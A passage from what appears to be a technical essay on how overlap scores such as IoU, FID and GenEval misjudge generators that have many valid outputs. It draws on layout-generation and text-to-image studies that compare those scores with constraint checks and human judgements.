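This is best-of-k scoring used for training, and it has the same blind spot. If there are ten predictors and three good positions, up to seven predictors may never win. They never learn anything, but the model can still pick them when it generates a layout. So Nguyen and colleagues added a layer that gives each predictor $i$ a probability $\varphi_i$ of being chosen, and they train on

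$$-\log(\varphi_i)\cdot\lVert \hat y_i-y\rVert_1$$

for the winner, where $\hat y_i$ is its box and $y$ the real one. Once the winner's box is close, the network can lower the loss by raising the winner's probability, which takes probability away from predictors that never win. In a toy example with ten predictors and three correct positions, the chance of picking an untrained predictor fell below 1%, compared with 20–30% for an earlier variant of the winner-takes-all loss. The frequencies were still off, as one of the three positions got 49% of the probability. Nguyen and colleagues suggest resetting the winners to equal probabilities afterwards.

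LayoutMCL did much better than two earlier layout models. Its FID was 8 on mobile app screens, against 55 and 183, and 26 on magazine pages, against 337 and 1,885. A network trained to spot fake layouts rejected 12% of LayoutMCL's app screens, between 54% and 93% of the earlier models' screens, and 5% of real ones. The exact FID values are probably unreliable because each dataset had only 100 generated layouts, but the differences are very large. The evidence for diversity is weaker, and consists mainly of five sample layouts from each model for each of three starting points. The other models' samples were the best five of 100, while LayoutMCL's were the first five it produced.

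### Do better image models really vary less?

A trade-off between diversity and accuracy could come entirely from the score. We can test this with a score that gives every valid output full marks. In the road example, a checker that tests only whether the car is on the road gives 1 to both the perfect sampler and the generator that always puts the car in the middle. If accuracy still falls as diversity rises under such a score, the trade-off comes from the models.

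Diversity needs careful measurement too. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) tested 12 diversity measures on sets of sentences that had to use given words, such as "dog", "couple" and "park". Measures based on shared word sequences gave high diversity scores to nonsense sentences and to sentences with their words in random order. They also scored four rewordings of one sentence about a couple walking a dog as more diverse than four sentences with different content. For both good and bad sentences, measures that compare meaning agreed better with the paper's reference ratings, which came from the language model GPT-4o and matched human annotators about 81% of the time.

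*Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (Astolfi, Careil and colleagues, 2024) is the main early study of the trade-off for images. The study compared four versions of one family of open text-to-image models, generating ten images for each of 5,000 captions. Consistency was the share of questions about the prompt's content that another model answered correctly from the image. Diversity was how much the ten images differed, according to a network that approximates human perception of similarity.

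The older versions gave the most diverse images. A newer one, XL, was the most consistent, with at least 95% of the questions answered correctly, but its images for a prompt were more alike. Three of the four versions have an adjustable guidance scale, which sets how strongly the prompt steers the image. Raising it usually increased consistency and reduced diversity, and consistency rose most between 1 and 3. Generating many images and keeping only those that best matched the prompt had the same effect, but weaker.

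The trade-off between consistency and diversity can't be an artefact of overlap scoring, since a varied set of images can yield correct answers to every question. The trade-off between realism and diversity is less clear. One of the study's two realism measures compared each generated image with real images for the same prompt. On captions that each came from a single photograph, this is a reference-based score, so the inequality at the start of this section applies. But the other measure, which tests whether an image falls within the range of real images as a whole, also showed a trade-off.

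Astolfi and colleagues left open whether the trade-offs are fundamental, and all four models are now old. In *DiverseVAR*, Park, Phunyaphibarn and colleagues (2025) found the same lack of variety in a newer type of generator, which draws an image at low resolution and then adds detail in steps. Even simple prompts often gave nearly identical images. In one such model, Infinity, lowering the guidance scale from 9 to 2 hardly changed the diversity, and raising the temperature enough to get much more variety ruined the images.

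Adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt during the first steps worked better, but it damaged the images too. An added repair step returns to a coarser version of the partly finished image and redraws the details without noise. The table shows the results for Infinity with 1,000 prompts and ten images per prompt. The first column estimates how many of the ten images are effectively different, and the second gives the rating from a model trained on human preferences.

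| Version of Infinity | Different images out of 10 | Preference score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 | 1.22 | 19.2 |
| With noise | 7.7 | 0.49 | 15.5 |
| With noise and redrawing | 6.1 | 1.08 | 15.3 |

The preference score doesn't compare an image with a reference, so its fall from 1.22 to 0.49 is a real loss of quality. FID improved at the same step because a varied set can resemble the real images better even if single images are worse. With the redrawing step, diversity rose by about half while the preference score fell by 11%. For a video model with the same design, the diversity score rose from 0.27 to 0.49 while quality stayed at 0.80 to 0.81. Much of the sameness therefore came from how these models sampled, although about 6% of the most diverse images still had visible flaws.

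### When the score becomes the training goal

Training a generator on a biased score can also make the generator biased. Developers often fine-tune generators to maximise a reward, a score from a model of human preferences. Like an average overlap score, an average reward cannot exceed that of the best single output, so a generator trained only to maximise reward should end up giving one answer to each prompt. To prevent this, developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the generator moves too far from the original model.

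*Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2024) compares several penalties for tuning an image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, to human preferences. The usual penalty, reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, tends to let a model concentrate on a few favoured outputs. The choice of penalty considerably affected the trade-off between human preference and diversity. Jensen–Shannon divergence gave the best balance and also the highest preference scores.

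Language models can lose much of their variety when they are tuned to follow instructions and human preferences. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, asked two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, for ten answers to each of a set of open-ended prompts. The base version, trained only to continue text, gave 8.1 different answers out of ten on average, with an average reward of 1.28. The tuned version gave 2.6 different answers, with a reward of 7.62. A separate model assigned the rewards without using a reference.

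But it is possible to do better than either version. Wang and colleagues switch between the two within each answer. For example, the base version chooses the next word when its uncertainty is high, since several continuations are then plausible, and the tuned version supplies punctuation and function words. The combination did 21.3% better on diversity and quality together than the strongest existing method that leaves the models' training unchanged, and human judges supported the result.

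## What does the evidence from layout generation show?

The calculations so far show that an overlap score can penalize a generator that makes no mistakes, but not how large the effect is for real generators. Layout research is useful here because several studies report IoU alongside other scores for the same layouts, and some also check whether each layout satisfies the constraints in its description. If IoU changes a lot while constraint satisfaction barely changes, most of the change in IoU must come from something other than how well the layouts follow their descriptions.

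### Scores that share a name

Papers use "IoU" or "mIoU" for scores that measure different things. Chen and colleagues use "mIoU" for mean IoU. *Constrained Graphic Layout Generation via Latent Optimization* (Kikuchi, Otani and colleagues, 2021) introduced maximum IoU, which scores whole collections of layouts. It was introduced for generators that arrange a given list of element types, such as a title, two text blocks and an image.

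The calculation has two steps. Take a generated layout $B$ and a real layout $B'$ with the same $N$ labels. Their similarity is the mean IoU under the best pairing $\pi$ of boxes with the same label:

$$g(B,B',L)=\max_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{IoU}\big(b_i,b'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

Then, with $M$ generated layouts and $M$ real ones, the program pairs up whole layouts so that the average similarity is as high as possible:

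$$\mathrm{MaxIoU}=\max_{\pi}\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}g\big(B_m,B'_{\pi(m)},L_m\big)$$

$L_m$ is the list of element types in layout $m$. Two layouts can form a pair only if their lists are identical, including the number of elements of each type.

Maximum IoU, which pairs whole layouts, gives credit for variety on a one-to-many task, but only if many references share the same element types. In the dog-and-cat example, suppose a generator picks one of the eight equally likely arrangements at random each time. If the collection holds only one real layout with a dog and a cat, the expected score is 0.125, the same as with mean IoU. With eight such real layouts and eight outputs, about half of the outputs are paired with an identical real layout and the expected score is 0.51. With a hundred of each, it is 0.85. For a generator that repeats one arrangement, it stays at 0.125 in all three cases.

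The drawback is that the pairing depends only on element types. Suppose the caption is "a dog to the left of a cat" and the model puts the dog on the right. If another photograph in the collection has the dog on the right, the program can pair the output with that photograph and give the mistake full marks. This is harmless when the input is only a list of types, but a caption usually includes more information.

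Element overlap, a third score, measures how much a layout's own boxes cover one another. It needs no reference, and lower is usually better. Otani and colleagues also discuss MeanIoU, which merges all the boxes of a category into one region before comparing two layouts. Two of the studies below, *A Parse-Then-Place Approach for Generating Graphic Layouts from Textual Descriptions* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2023) and *LayoutCoT* (Shi, Su and colleagues, 2025), use "mIoU" to mean maximum IoU, not MeanIoU.

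Otani and colleagues list the scores used in 18 papers on layout generation. By my count, 13 used FID, eight used maximum IoU, and only five measured how often the layouts satisfied or violated given constraints.

### Problems with maximum IoU and FID

Otani and colleagues had five models generate app screens from scratch, choosing the element types themselves. Maximum IoU could score only the screens whose list of element types matched that of a real screen, which was 18% on average. MaskGIT had the highest maximum IoU, 0.58 against 0.48 for LayoutDM, but a much worse FID, 52 against 6.7 (lower is better). Otani and colleagues therefore recommend maximum IoU only when the input fixes the element types. In that setting, it ranked the five models in the same order as two other similarity scores on app screens, though even the best model reached only 0.28.

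Another experiment compared a collection of real app screens with deliberately damaged copies, in which 10% to 50% of the elements had their boxes moved by up to a tenth of the canvas or their labels changed. The maximum IoU values for different amounts of damage overlapped, so a more damaged collection could score higher than a less damaged one. FID was steadier but couldn't separate 10% damage from 20%. A version of LTSim that compares whole collections separated all the levels.

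I don't think this settles which score is best for one-to-many tasks. A score does better on this test if it detects any departure from the original layouts, including valid rearrangements. Otani and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ratings, because they doubt that people judge layout similarity reliably enough.

Page and screen layouts also contain many thin boxes, whose IoU falls sharply with small errors in position. If a model draws a headline 200 pixels wide and 12 high, but places it 12 pixels too low, the IoU is 0, even though the shift is barely visible. The same shift gives a 200 by 200 pixel photograph an IoU of 0.89.

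FID has a different weakness, since its value depends on the network that supplies the statistics. Kikuchi and colleagues turned real layouts upside down, which puts titles at the bottom, and measured the FID between these and the originals. With a network trained only to tell real layouts from noisy ones, the FID was 3.4, which suggests the two collections are nearly identical. With a network also trained to reconstruct the boxes' positions, it was 100. FID values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same network.

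### Low overlap, useful layouts

In a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the language model GPT-3.5 named nearly all the reference objects but reached a mean IoU of only 0.24. Part of that score depended on the prompt. With eight worked examples, GPT-3.5 named 97.1% of the objects and had a mean IoU of 0.20. When the examples also explained the reasoning behind each layout, the share of objects named rose by only 0.3 points, but mean IoU rose by a fifth. The layouts had become more like the photographs, which could mean that they were better or just more typical.

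In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested the layouts without comparing them with reference boxes. They fed the layouts to an image generator and used an object detector to count how many of the objects in each caption appeared in the picture. Without a layout, the generator (Stable Diffusion) included 78.3% of the objects. With an add-on that lets it follow a layout, it included 84.3% using the reference layouts and 83.3% using GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5's layouts thus gave five sixths of the benefit of the reference layouts, despite sharing so little area with them. Another layout-following generator included 84.5% of the objects with the reference layouts and 83.3% with GPT-3.5's.

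This is only a weak test of the layouts, since the detector checks only whether a dog is in the picture, not whether it is on the correct side of the parking meter. The add-on was also active only during the first fifth of the drawing process, so the generator could repair some bad layouts. FID was worse with GPT-3.5's layouts, at 29.0 compared with 22.7 for the reference layouts. Some of that difference is expected, because images drawn from the layouts of real photographs should resemble those photographs more.

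### IoU, constraint checks and human judgement on the same layouts

Lin and colleagues provide better evidence, because they scored the same generators by maximum IoU, constraint satisfaction and human judgment. Trained annotators wrote descriptions of 4,790 web pages and 2,412 app screens. Each description starts with a summary, such as "A page for selling mugs", followed by what the page should contain. The annotators also turned each description into a formal list of constraints. A typical web page has about 10 elements, and its description has about 11 constraints.

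The parse-then-place system works in two stages. A language model first translates the description into formal constraints, so "a news heading at the top" becomes an element of type "title" with position "top". A second model then generates a layout from the constraints and adds elements the description leaves out, such as background images.

Lin and colleagues measured the share of requirements that layouts met in three categories. Type consistency covers requirements about element types, and position and size consistency covers requirements such as "at the top" or "small". Hierarchy consistency covers groupings, such as three news items that each have a title and a summary. They could compute hierarchy consistency only for their own system, because groups are hard to recover from the other models' layouts.

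Lin and colleagues also ran a user study with seven participants. Each participant saw 100 descriptions, each with layouts from three models, and chose the layout that best matched the description and the one that looked best. Two of the models, SR-BERT and Text2Scene, are systems for arranging objects in scenes that the researchers adapted.

| Model | Maximum IoU | Type consistency | Position and size consistency | Chosen as best match | Chosen as best looking |
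|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Web pages** | | | | | |
| Parse-then-place | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 47.6% | 52.2% |
| SR-BERT | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 27.4% | 25.2% |
| Text2Scene | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 25.0% | 22.6% |
| **App screens** | | | | | |
| Parse-then-place | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 56.0% | 62.5% |
| SR-BERT | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 24.0% | 20.5% |
| Text2Scene | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 20.0% | 17.0% |

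The three models rank in the same order on every measure, which supports using maximum IoU to rank them. But the gaps between them vary widely by measure. On web pages, parse-then-place has three times the maximum IoU of SR-BERT, while its type consistency is only 3 points higher and its position and size consistency 17 points higher. Someone who read only the IoU column would conclude that SR-BERT mostly fails to follow the descriptions, when it meets most of the individual requirements.

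The evidence of agreement with people is also weaker than it looks. Seven participants each judged 100 descriptions, and the study had 700 descriptions (500 for web pages and 200 for app screens), so apparently only one person judged each. Parse-then-place's lead is far too large to be chance. The order of the other two is uncertain, since on web pages participants chose SR-BERT as the best match 137 times and Text2Scene 125 times. The layouts' appearance may also have influenced how people judged the match. SR-BERT's web pages had an element overlap of 0.65, compared with 0.13 for real pages, and a participant who sees text printed over other text may not check whether all the elements are there.

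The constraint rates count individual constraints, but an output is valid only if it meets all of them, so the rates don't give the share of valid outputs either. A model that met each of 11 constraints independently with a probability of 85% would meet all 11 on 17% of pages. Errors probably cluster on difficult pages, which would make the true share higher, but Lin and colleagues don't report it.

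### What moves IoU without moving constraint satisfaction?

Lin and colleagues also changed parts of their system one at a time. In the one-stage version, a single model turns the description directly into a layout. In the pretrained version, the layout model is first trained on 1.5 million web pages without descriptions. In the last row, the annotators' list of constraints replaces the first stage's output.

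| Version (web pages) | Maximum IoU | Type consistency | Position and size consistency | FID | Element overlap | Unique matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, no pretraining | 0.317 | 0.862 | 0.769 | 4.32 | 0.301 | 0.524 |
| Two stages, no pretraining | 0.577 | 0.873 | 0.774 | 3.81 | 0.245 | 0.630 |
| Two stages, pretrained | 0.684 | 0.886 | 0.809 | 2.96 | 0.138 | 0.508 |
| Pretrained, with the correct constraints | 0.687 | 0.953 | 0.829 | 2.66 | 0.130 | 0.505 |

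Removing the two-stage design cut maximum IoU from 0.577 to 0.317, but type consistency fell by only about 1 point and position and size consistency by half a point. The one-stage model followed the descriptions almost as well, but its layouts were much less like the real ones.

The one-stage model also did worse on FID, which rose from 3.81 to 4.32, and on element overlap, which rose from 0.245 to 0.301, further from the 0.134 of real pages. So some of the lost IoU reflects layouts that were worse in ways the descriptions don't mention, such as colliding elements. The constraint checks missed this because people don't write in a description that the text should not cover the button. I don't see a way to tell from these figures how much of the IoU gap comes from bad layouts and how much from valid alternatives.

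The last row shows the opposite failure. With the correct constraints, the share of unmet type requirements fell from 11.4% to 4.7%, but maximum IoU rose by only 0.003. If Lin and colleagues' program follows the original definition, a likely reason is that a layout with the wrong element types has no partner with the same list of types, so the program leaves it out of the average instead of giving it a low score. Whatever the reason, a developer who tracked only maximum IoU would have seen almost no sign that the generator had become considerably better at following instructions.

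Pretraining raised maximum IoU from 0.577 to 0.684 and lowered unique matches, a measure of diversity, from 0.630 to 0.508. Most of both changes came from the first 50,000 pages, which took maximum IoU to 0.662 and unique matches to 0.519. Pretraining also improved the constraint rates, FID and element overlap, so it did more than make the output repetitive, although the higher IoU and lower diversity resemble the trade-off in the previous section.

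Unique matches is also a crude measure. For each generated layout, a program finds the most similar layout in the training set, then divides the number of different training layouts it found by the number of generated ones. A broken layout can match a training layout that no other output matches, so fixing errors can lower the figure. The program measures similarity with a score called DocSim, and Otani and colleagues showed that this score gives large elements much more weight than small ones. In one of their examples, a layout with its small elements deleted scored higher than an exact copy. The measure also describes variety across the whole test set, but one-to-many tasks require variety among the outputs for a single description.

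Maximum IoU gave odd results on long pages too. It was 0.67 for pages with fewer than 7 elements and 0.88 for pages with 15 to 20, although a long page can differ from the reference in many more ways. FID worsened from 5.3 to 16.1, partly because there were fewer long pages to compare. The requirement for identical element types may also explain the rise in maximum IoU. Few long pages will have exactly the same list of elements as a real page, and those that do may follow a common template.

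### A newer system that trails only on IoU

LayoutCoT shows the same conflict with a newer type of generator. Shi and colleagues use GPT-4 without further training. For each request, their program retrieves real layouts as examples, GPT-4 drafts ten layouts, and an automatic ranking picks one. GPT-4 then revises the chosen layout in three steps, first the positions, then the sizes, then fine adjustments. The table compares the results on descriptions of web pages with those of Mockup, a 2021 model. The values for real pages come from Lin and colleagues.

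| Model | Maximum IoU | FID | Misalignment | Element overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mockup | 0.193 | 37.0 | 0.0059 | 0.435 |
| Parse-then-place | 0.684 | 2.96 | 0.0008 | 0.138 |
| LayoutCoT | 0.199 | 1.73 | 0.00006 | 0.006 |
| Real web pages | – | – | 0.0007 | 0.134 |

LayoutCoT is level with Mockup on maximum IoU and far behind parse-then-place. It beats both on the other three scores, where Mockup is by far the worst. When Shi and colleagues replaced GPT-4 and its revision steps with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, FID improved further to 1.02, but maximum IoU fell to 0.164.

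One possible explanation is that GPT-4 designs good pages that don't follow the usual layouts in this collection. Parse-then-place had seen 1.5 million pages from the same crawl as the test pages, so it could learn where such pages usually put a logo or a row of links. LayoutCoT was given only ten examples when drafting and four when revising. If this explanation is right, much of parse-then-place's lead in IoU comes from its familiarity with the collection.

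But LayoutCoT might also be worse at following the descriptions, and the published scores can't rule this out. FID, misalignment and element overlap don't measure whether a page matches its description, so a generator could score well on all three with good-looking pages that have nothing to do with the requests. Shi and colleagues write that LayoutCoT often fulfils the descriptions better, but they report no constraint satisfaction rates for this task. Running Lin and colleagues' constraint checks on LayoutCoT's pages would be an easy way to find out.

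LayoutCoT's lead in element overlap is also less impressive than it looks. Real web pages have an overlap of 0.134 because designers put headings on background images and buttons on panels. LayoutCoT's overlap is about 22 times lower, if the two papers compute it the same way. Otani and colleagues recommend always reporting the value for real layouts, because a model that scores better than they do may be over-optimised for the metric.

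Shi and colleagues found that bad poster layouts can get good overlap scores. LayoutPrompter, an earlier language-model system, had less overlap than their own system, LayoutCoT (0.0005 compared with 0.0013), but many of its posters had tiny boxes crowded into the top left corner. Tiny boxes rarely overlap, so these useless posters scored very well. They therefore added a score that compares the average area of each element type with its average in the training data, and deducts points only when the two differ by more than 10%. LayoutPrompter got 0.865 out of 1 and LayoutCoT got 1.000. This score catches the tiny boxes, but because it only uses averages, a generator that made half of its boxes far too small and half far too large could still get full marks.

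In the same paper, Shi and colleagues also report maximum IoU for app screens under several kinds of input, and the scores rise as the input fixes more of the layout. LayoutFormer++, an earlier model, scored 0.43 when it received only the element types, 0.62 when it also received their sizes, and 0.82 when it had to tidy up a slightly disturbed version of a real screen. LayoutCoT scored 0.72, 0.80 and 0.89 on the same three tasks. Another model, BLT, went from 0.22 with types alone to 0.60 with types and sizes. Some of this improvement is real, because a more specific input makes the task easier. But a more specific input also leaves fewer valid alternatives, so models are penalized less often for choosing one. By the standards of these models, a maximum IoU of 0.6 would be poor for tidying up but good for types alone.

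### How papers from 2026 use IoU

In *PlayGround*, Lee, Heo and colleagues (2026) leave IoU out of their main results. Their system arranges given images and texts into a design, such as an advertisement, and checks the rendered canvas after each step. GPT-5 rated the finished designs from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including composition, text legibility and fit with the intended purpose. Two automatic checks measure how much of the text other elements cover and how busy the background is behind it. Lee and colleagues describe some of the system's designs as "plausible alternatives to the ground truth", which an overlap score would mark down.

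An advantage of this approach is that it rates the reference like any other design, so a generator could in principle beat it. That is impossible with an overlap score such as IoU, which gives the reference full marks by definition. In one test collection, GPT-5 gave the human-made originals an average of 4.24 across the six criteria, PlayGround's designs 4.00, and those of the best competing system 3.53.

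The ratings could be biased toward PlayGround, though, because a model related to the judge helps select its designs. At every step, PlayGround generates five candidates, and this model, GPT-5.6 Luna, picks one or triggers another attempt. Replacing this step with a random choice lowered the average rating from 3.96 to 3.70, more than any other change to the system. Part of the benefit of this selection may come from preferences that the two models share but people don't. PlayGround still uses IoU internally to find finished designs that can serve as examples, because the aim there is to find a similar structure.

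Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *IDEAL-Bench* that matching estimated objects to real ones can fail even when there is one correct answer. In their benchmark, a model sees a picture of a room and estimates the position, size and orientation of each visible object, so the reference is the actual room. For bedrooms and living rooms, the scoring program pairs each estimated object with a real one of the same type. But classrooms, libraries and offices contain dozens of identical objects in rows, and Cai and colleagues call matching them one by one "ill-posed".

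Mean IoU can give a larger placement error a much better score than a smaller one. Suppose a row has ten desks, each 1 metre wide, with their left edges 2 metres apart. If a model places the whole row 1 metre too far to the right, every desk lands in a gap and mean IoU is 0. If the error is 2 metres, nine of the desks land exactly where the next desk should be, and mean IoU is 0.9.

For these rooms, Cai and colleagues instead measure whether the objects form a regular grid and whether the grid is in the right place. Most models produced regular grids, and GPT-4o scored 100% for regularity, but no model scored above 30% for placement, a difference that averaging the two scores would hide.

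Cai and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.7 as a judge to compare pictures of the reconstructed rooms with the originals for six of the models. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with human ratings. The judge's ranking of the six models matched the ranking by the benchmark's overall numerical score except that GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 swapped second and fifth place, which lowers the rank correlation between the two rankings to 0.49.

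The overall score averages 11 measures, including the share of objects whose IoU with their real counterpart reaches 0.15. On this task, where the output is supposed to look like the reference, that share alone matched the judge's ranking of the six models better than the overall score did. Its correlation with the judge's ranking was 0.94, with only GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changing places. However, six models is a small sample, several of the shares are within about a point of each other, and the IoU measure leaves out rooms with rows of furniture.

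## What does the evidence from text-to-image generation show?

Developers of text-to-image models rarely score a picture by its overlap with a reference image. Many more pictures than layouts can fit the same caption, so similarity to a single photograph is very weak evidence of a picture's quality.

### One caption and one photograph

Pixel-by-pixel comparison with a stored photograph can give a correct picture a worse score than a blank one. Suppose the photograph shows a black dog on white snow, and the dog fills a tenth of the frame. If a generator draws the same dog elsewhere on the snow, without overlapping its original position, a fifth of the pixels are wrong, half where the dog is in the photograph and half where it is in the generated picture. A blank white picture gets only a tenth of the pixels wrong.

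Some researchers instead ran a captioning model on the generated picture and scored its description against the prompt with BLEU or a similar measure. But *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the captioning model may leave out what matters. In the paper's tests, this approach had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with human judgements of how well the pictures matched their prompts.

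Many prompts have no corresponding real image, including 2,081 of the 4,081 that Hu and colleagues collected. In *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues argue that people mainly use image generators for fiction, which cannot be photographed. *Human Preference Score* (2023) describes the target as the user's intention, which researchers can infer only from the prompt.

### Comparing whole collections

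FID compares whole collections of images rather than each output with a single photograph. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's DALL-E 2, reports an FID of 10.39 on COCO and describes computing FID on that dataset as "standard practice". *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) reports a better score, 7.27, for Google's Imagen. Human raters also judged that Imagen's pictures fitted the captions about as well as the original photographs did, although the pictures were different.

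In 2023, several groups found that FID disagreed with people's preferences. Kirstain and colleagues generated pictures for 100 COCO captions with nine models and had people compare them. The FID ranking had a correlation of −0.900 with the human ranking, so models that people liked more tended to have worse FID. *SDXL* compared three versions of Stable Diffusion on 10,000 COCO captions. The newest version, XL, had the worst FID, though people clearly preferred its pictures. *ImageReward* ranked six models and also found that FID did not match the human ranking.

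A failure of FID would have favored the work presented in each of these papers. *Pick-a-Pic* and *ImageReward* each introduced a competing score, and *SDXL* introduced the model that scored poorly on FID. Still, the papers used different sets of models, and their results support the same conclusion.

FID and human raters disagree partly because they measure different things. Kirstain and colleagues note that a higher guidance scale usually makes pictures more pleasing but worsens FID. Higher guidance also makes a model's outputs less diverse, which FID penalises but a person choosing between two pictures can't see. FID on COCO measures distance from amateur snapshots, so a model can get a worse FID for producing polished or stylised pictures that users want.

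FID is still in use. *SD3.5-Flash* (2025), a fast model trained to imitate a slower one, beat the slower model on two scores that predict human preferences and on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their prompts. But it had a worse FID than rival fast models. The paper attributes this to the slower model, which had a worse FID than the model the rivals imitated.

### Checking a picture with a detector and rules

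An alternative is to check whether the picture contains what the prompt asked for. Early scores of this kind could rate generated pictures above real photographs. *TISE* (Dinh, Nguyen and Hua, 2022) examined one called R-precision, which tests whether a program can pick out a picture's own caption from among 100 captions. Three generators scored between 92% and 96%, while real photographs scored 67%. The generators had been trained with the same text and image networks that computed the score, so they had learned to produce pictures that those networks scored highly. Scoring with independent networks reduced the problem.

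*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) became the standard test of this type. Its 553 templated prompts, such as "a photo of a dog and a cat", cover six tasks: one object, two objects, a count of two to four objects, a colour, a relative position, and two objects with different colours.

For each picture, the program runs an object detector that learned 80 types of object from COCO. It keeps every detection with a confidence above 0.3 and checks that all the requested objects are there. The other rules depend on the task:

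- **Count:** The number of detected objects must equal the number in the prompt. The program counts only detections with a confidence above 0.9, because the detector tends to draw too many boxes when a picture contains several similar objects.
- **Position:** The program compares the centres of the two boxes. An object is "left of" another only if its centre is further left by a minimum distance, which grows with the size of the boxes.
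- **Colour:** The program cuts out the object and replaces the background with grey. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, then picks the colour name that fits best.

A picture passes only if it meets every requirement. The program averages the passes within each task and then across the six tasks.

These rules need no reference. The earlier layout with both animals moved 40 pixels right and 60 down had a mean IoU of only 0.39, but a picture with that layout would pass for "a dog left of a cat" because the animals' centres are still 220 pixels apart. A picture with the animals swapped would correctly fail.

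Ghosh and colleagues checked GenEval's rules against the judgments of five human annotators for each of 1,200 images. GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure the similarity between the whole image and the whole prompt, agreed with the annotators 80% of the time but was 22 points worse than GenEval at counting. They also listed cases where GenEval failed, including objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same type, and simple drawings such as clip art.

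### Checking a picture with questions

GenEval handles only prompts its rules cover, but TIFA, by Hu and colleagues, works for any prompt because a language model writes the checks. For the prompt "A photo of three dogs", GPT-3 lists the elements *photo*, *three* and *dogs*, then writes two questions about each, one with the answer "yes" and one with the element itself as the answer. For *three*, the questions are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?"

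Another model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the program drops any question on which the two models disagree. Hu and colleagues had people review 1,000 of the remaining questions, and only 7 were unreasonable. Finally, a visual question-answering model answers the remaining questions about the picture, and the score is the share of correct answers.

This score had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human judgements, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. But the score gives partial credit to invalid outputs. If all six questions survive the filter, a picture of two dogs passes four of them and scores 0.67, although it doesn't match the prompt.

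A later method, VQAScore, uses a single question about whether the image shows what the whole prompt describes. The score is the model's probability of answering "yes".

Rule-based and question-based evaluations don't reward diversity or test whether a model interprets a vague prompt sensibly. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) calls it an open problem to measure whether a model interprets ambiguous prompts as people would expect or produces something generic.

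### How GenEval began to reject good pictures

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, tested whether GenEval still agreed with human judgements. They generated pictures for all 553 prompts with eight models, and again with more detailed versions of the prompts for the six models trained on such rewriting. Three people judged whether each picture matched the prompt, for a total of 23,226 judgements. The table shows the share of pictures that passed with the original prompts.

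| Model | GenEval's checker | Human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8% | 75.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The checker's score was within about 3 points of the human majority's for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points below it for Gemini. If the human majority was right, the checker rejected about a fifth of Gemini's valid pictures, or more if it also passed some invalid ones. The errors also changed the ranking, with the checker placing Gemini 3.4 points below Bagel and people placing it 5.4 points above. Papers often report improvements of 2 or 3 points on this test, which is much less than the error for Gemini.

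With the more detailed prompts, people accepted at least 94.8% of the pictures from each of the last four models in the table. These models had almost no room left to improve on GenEval, but this wasn't visible in the checker's scores of 80% to 87%.

Kamath and colleagues attribute GenEval's errors to its detector's training. COCO photographs usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. The detector recognised a table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labelled one generated by Bagel as a bench. The detector therefore favours pictures that resemble its training photographs, even though GenEval never compares a picture with a stored photograph. GenEval's rules also cause errors. In a correct picture of "a suitcase under a table", the two bounding boxes overlap so much that the program would probably reject it.

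### An audit of 227 rejected pictures

Mun, Cho and Ok (2026), in *EPIC*, found more evidence that GenEval rejects valid pictures. Their system, also called EPIC, turns a prompt into a list of requirements, checks each generated picture against the list, and edits or replaces the picture until it passes. EPIC scored 90.0% on GenEval, whose checker rejected 227 of its pictures. Mun and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review the rejected pictures, and it judged that 190 (84%) met the prompt.

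This included all 19 rejected pictures for prompts that asked only for one or two objects, 32 of 36 for positions and 35 of 41 for counts. In one case, the detector found only three of four microwaves. The lowest share was 29 of 41, for prompts about the colour of a single object.

The auditor was also a model, and it could have been too lenient. It accepted one picture of an apple that the checker had classified as pink, when the prompt asked for red. Mun and colleagues also audited only rejected pictures, so the 84% is not the share of valid pictures that GenEval rejects, and the audit could not find invalid pictures that passed. But the result fits the human judgements that Kamath and colleagues collected for other models.

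If GPT-5.5 judged every picture correctly and GenEval passed no invalid ones, EPIC's true score was about 98%. A simpler method that draws 32 pictures and keeps the best one scored 96.4% on GenEval, 6.4 points more than EPIC. Under the same assumptions, its true lead was at most about 2 points.

### A harder test with a softer score

Kamath and colleagues replaced GenEval with GenEval 2, which has 800 prompts. Each prompt contains 3 to 10 requirements, called atoms, with 100 prompts for each number of atoms. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven atoms: two counts, two attributes, two objects and a relation. Half of the 40 object types come from outside COCO.

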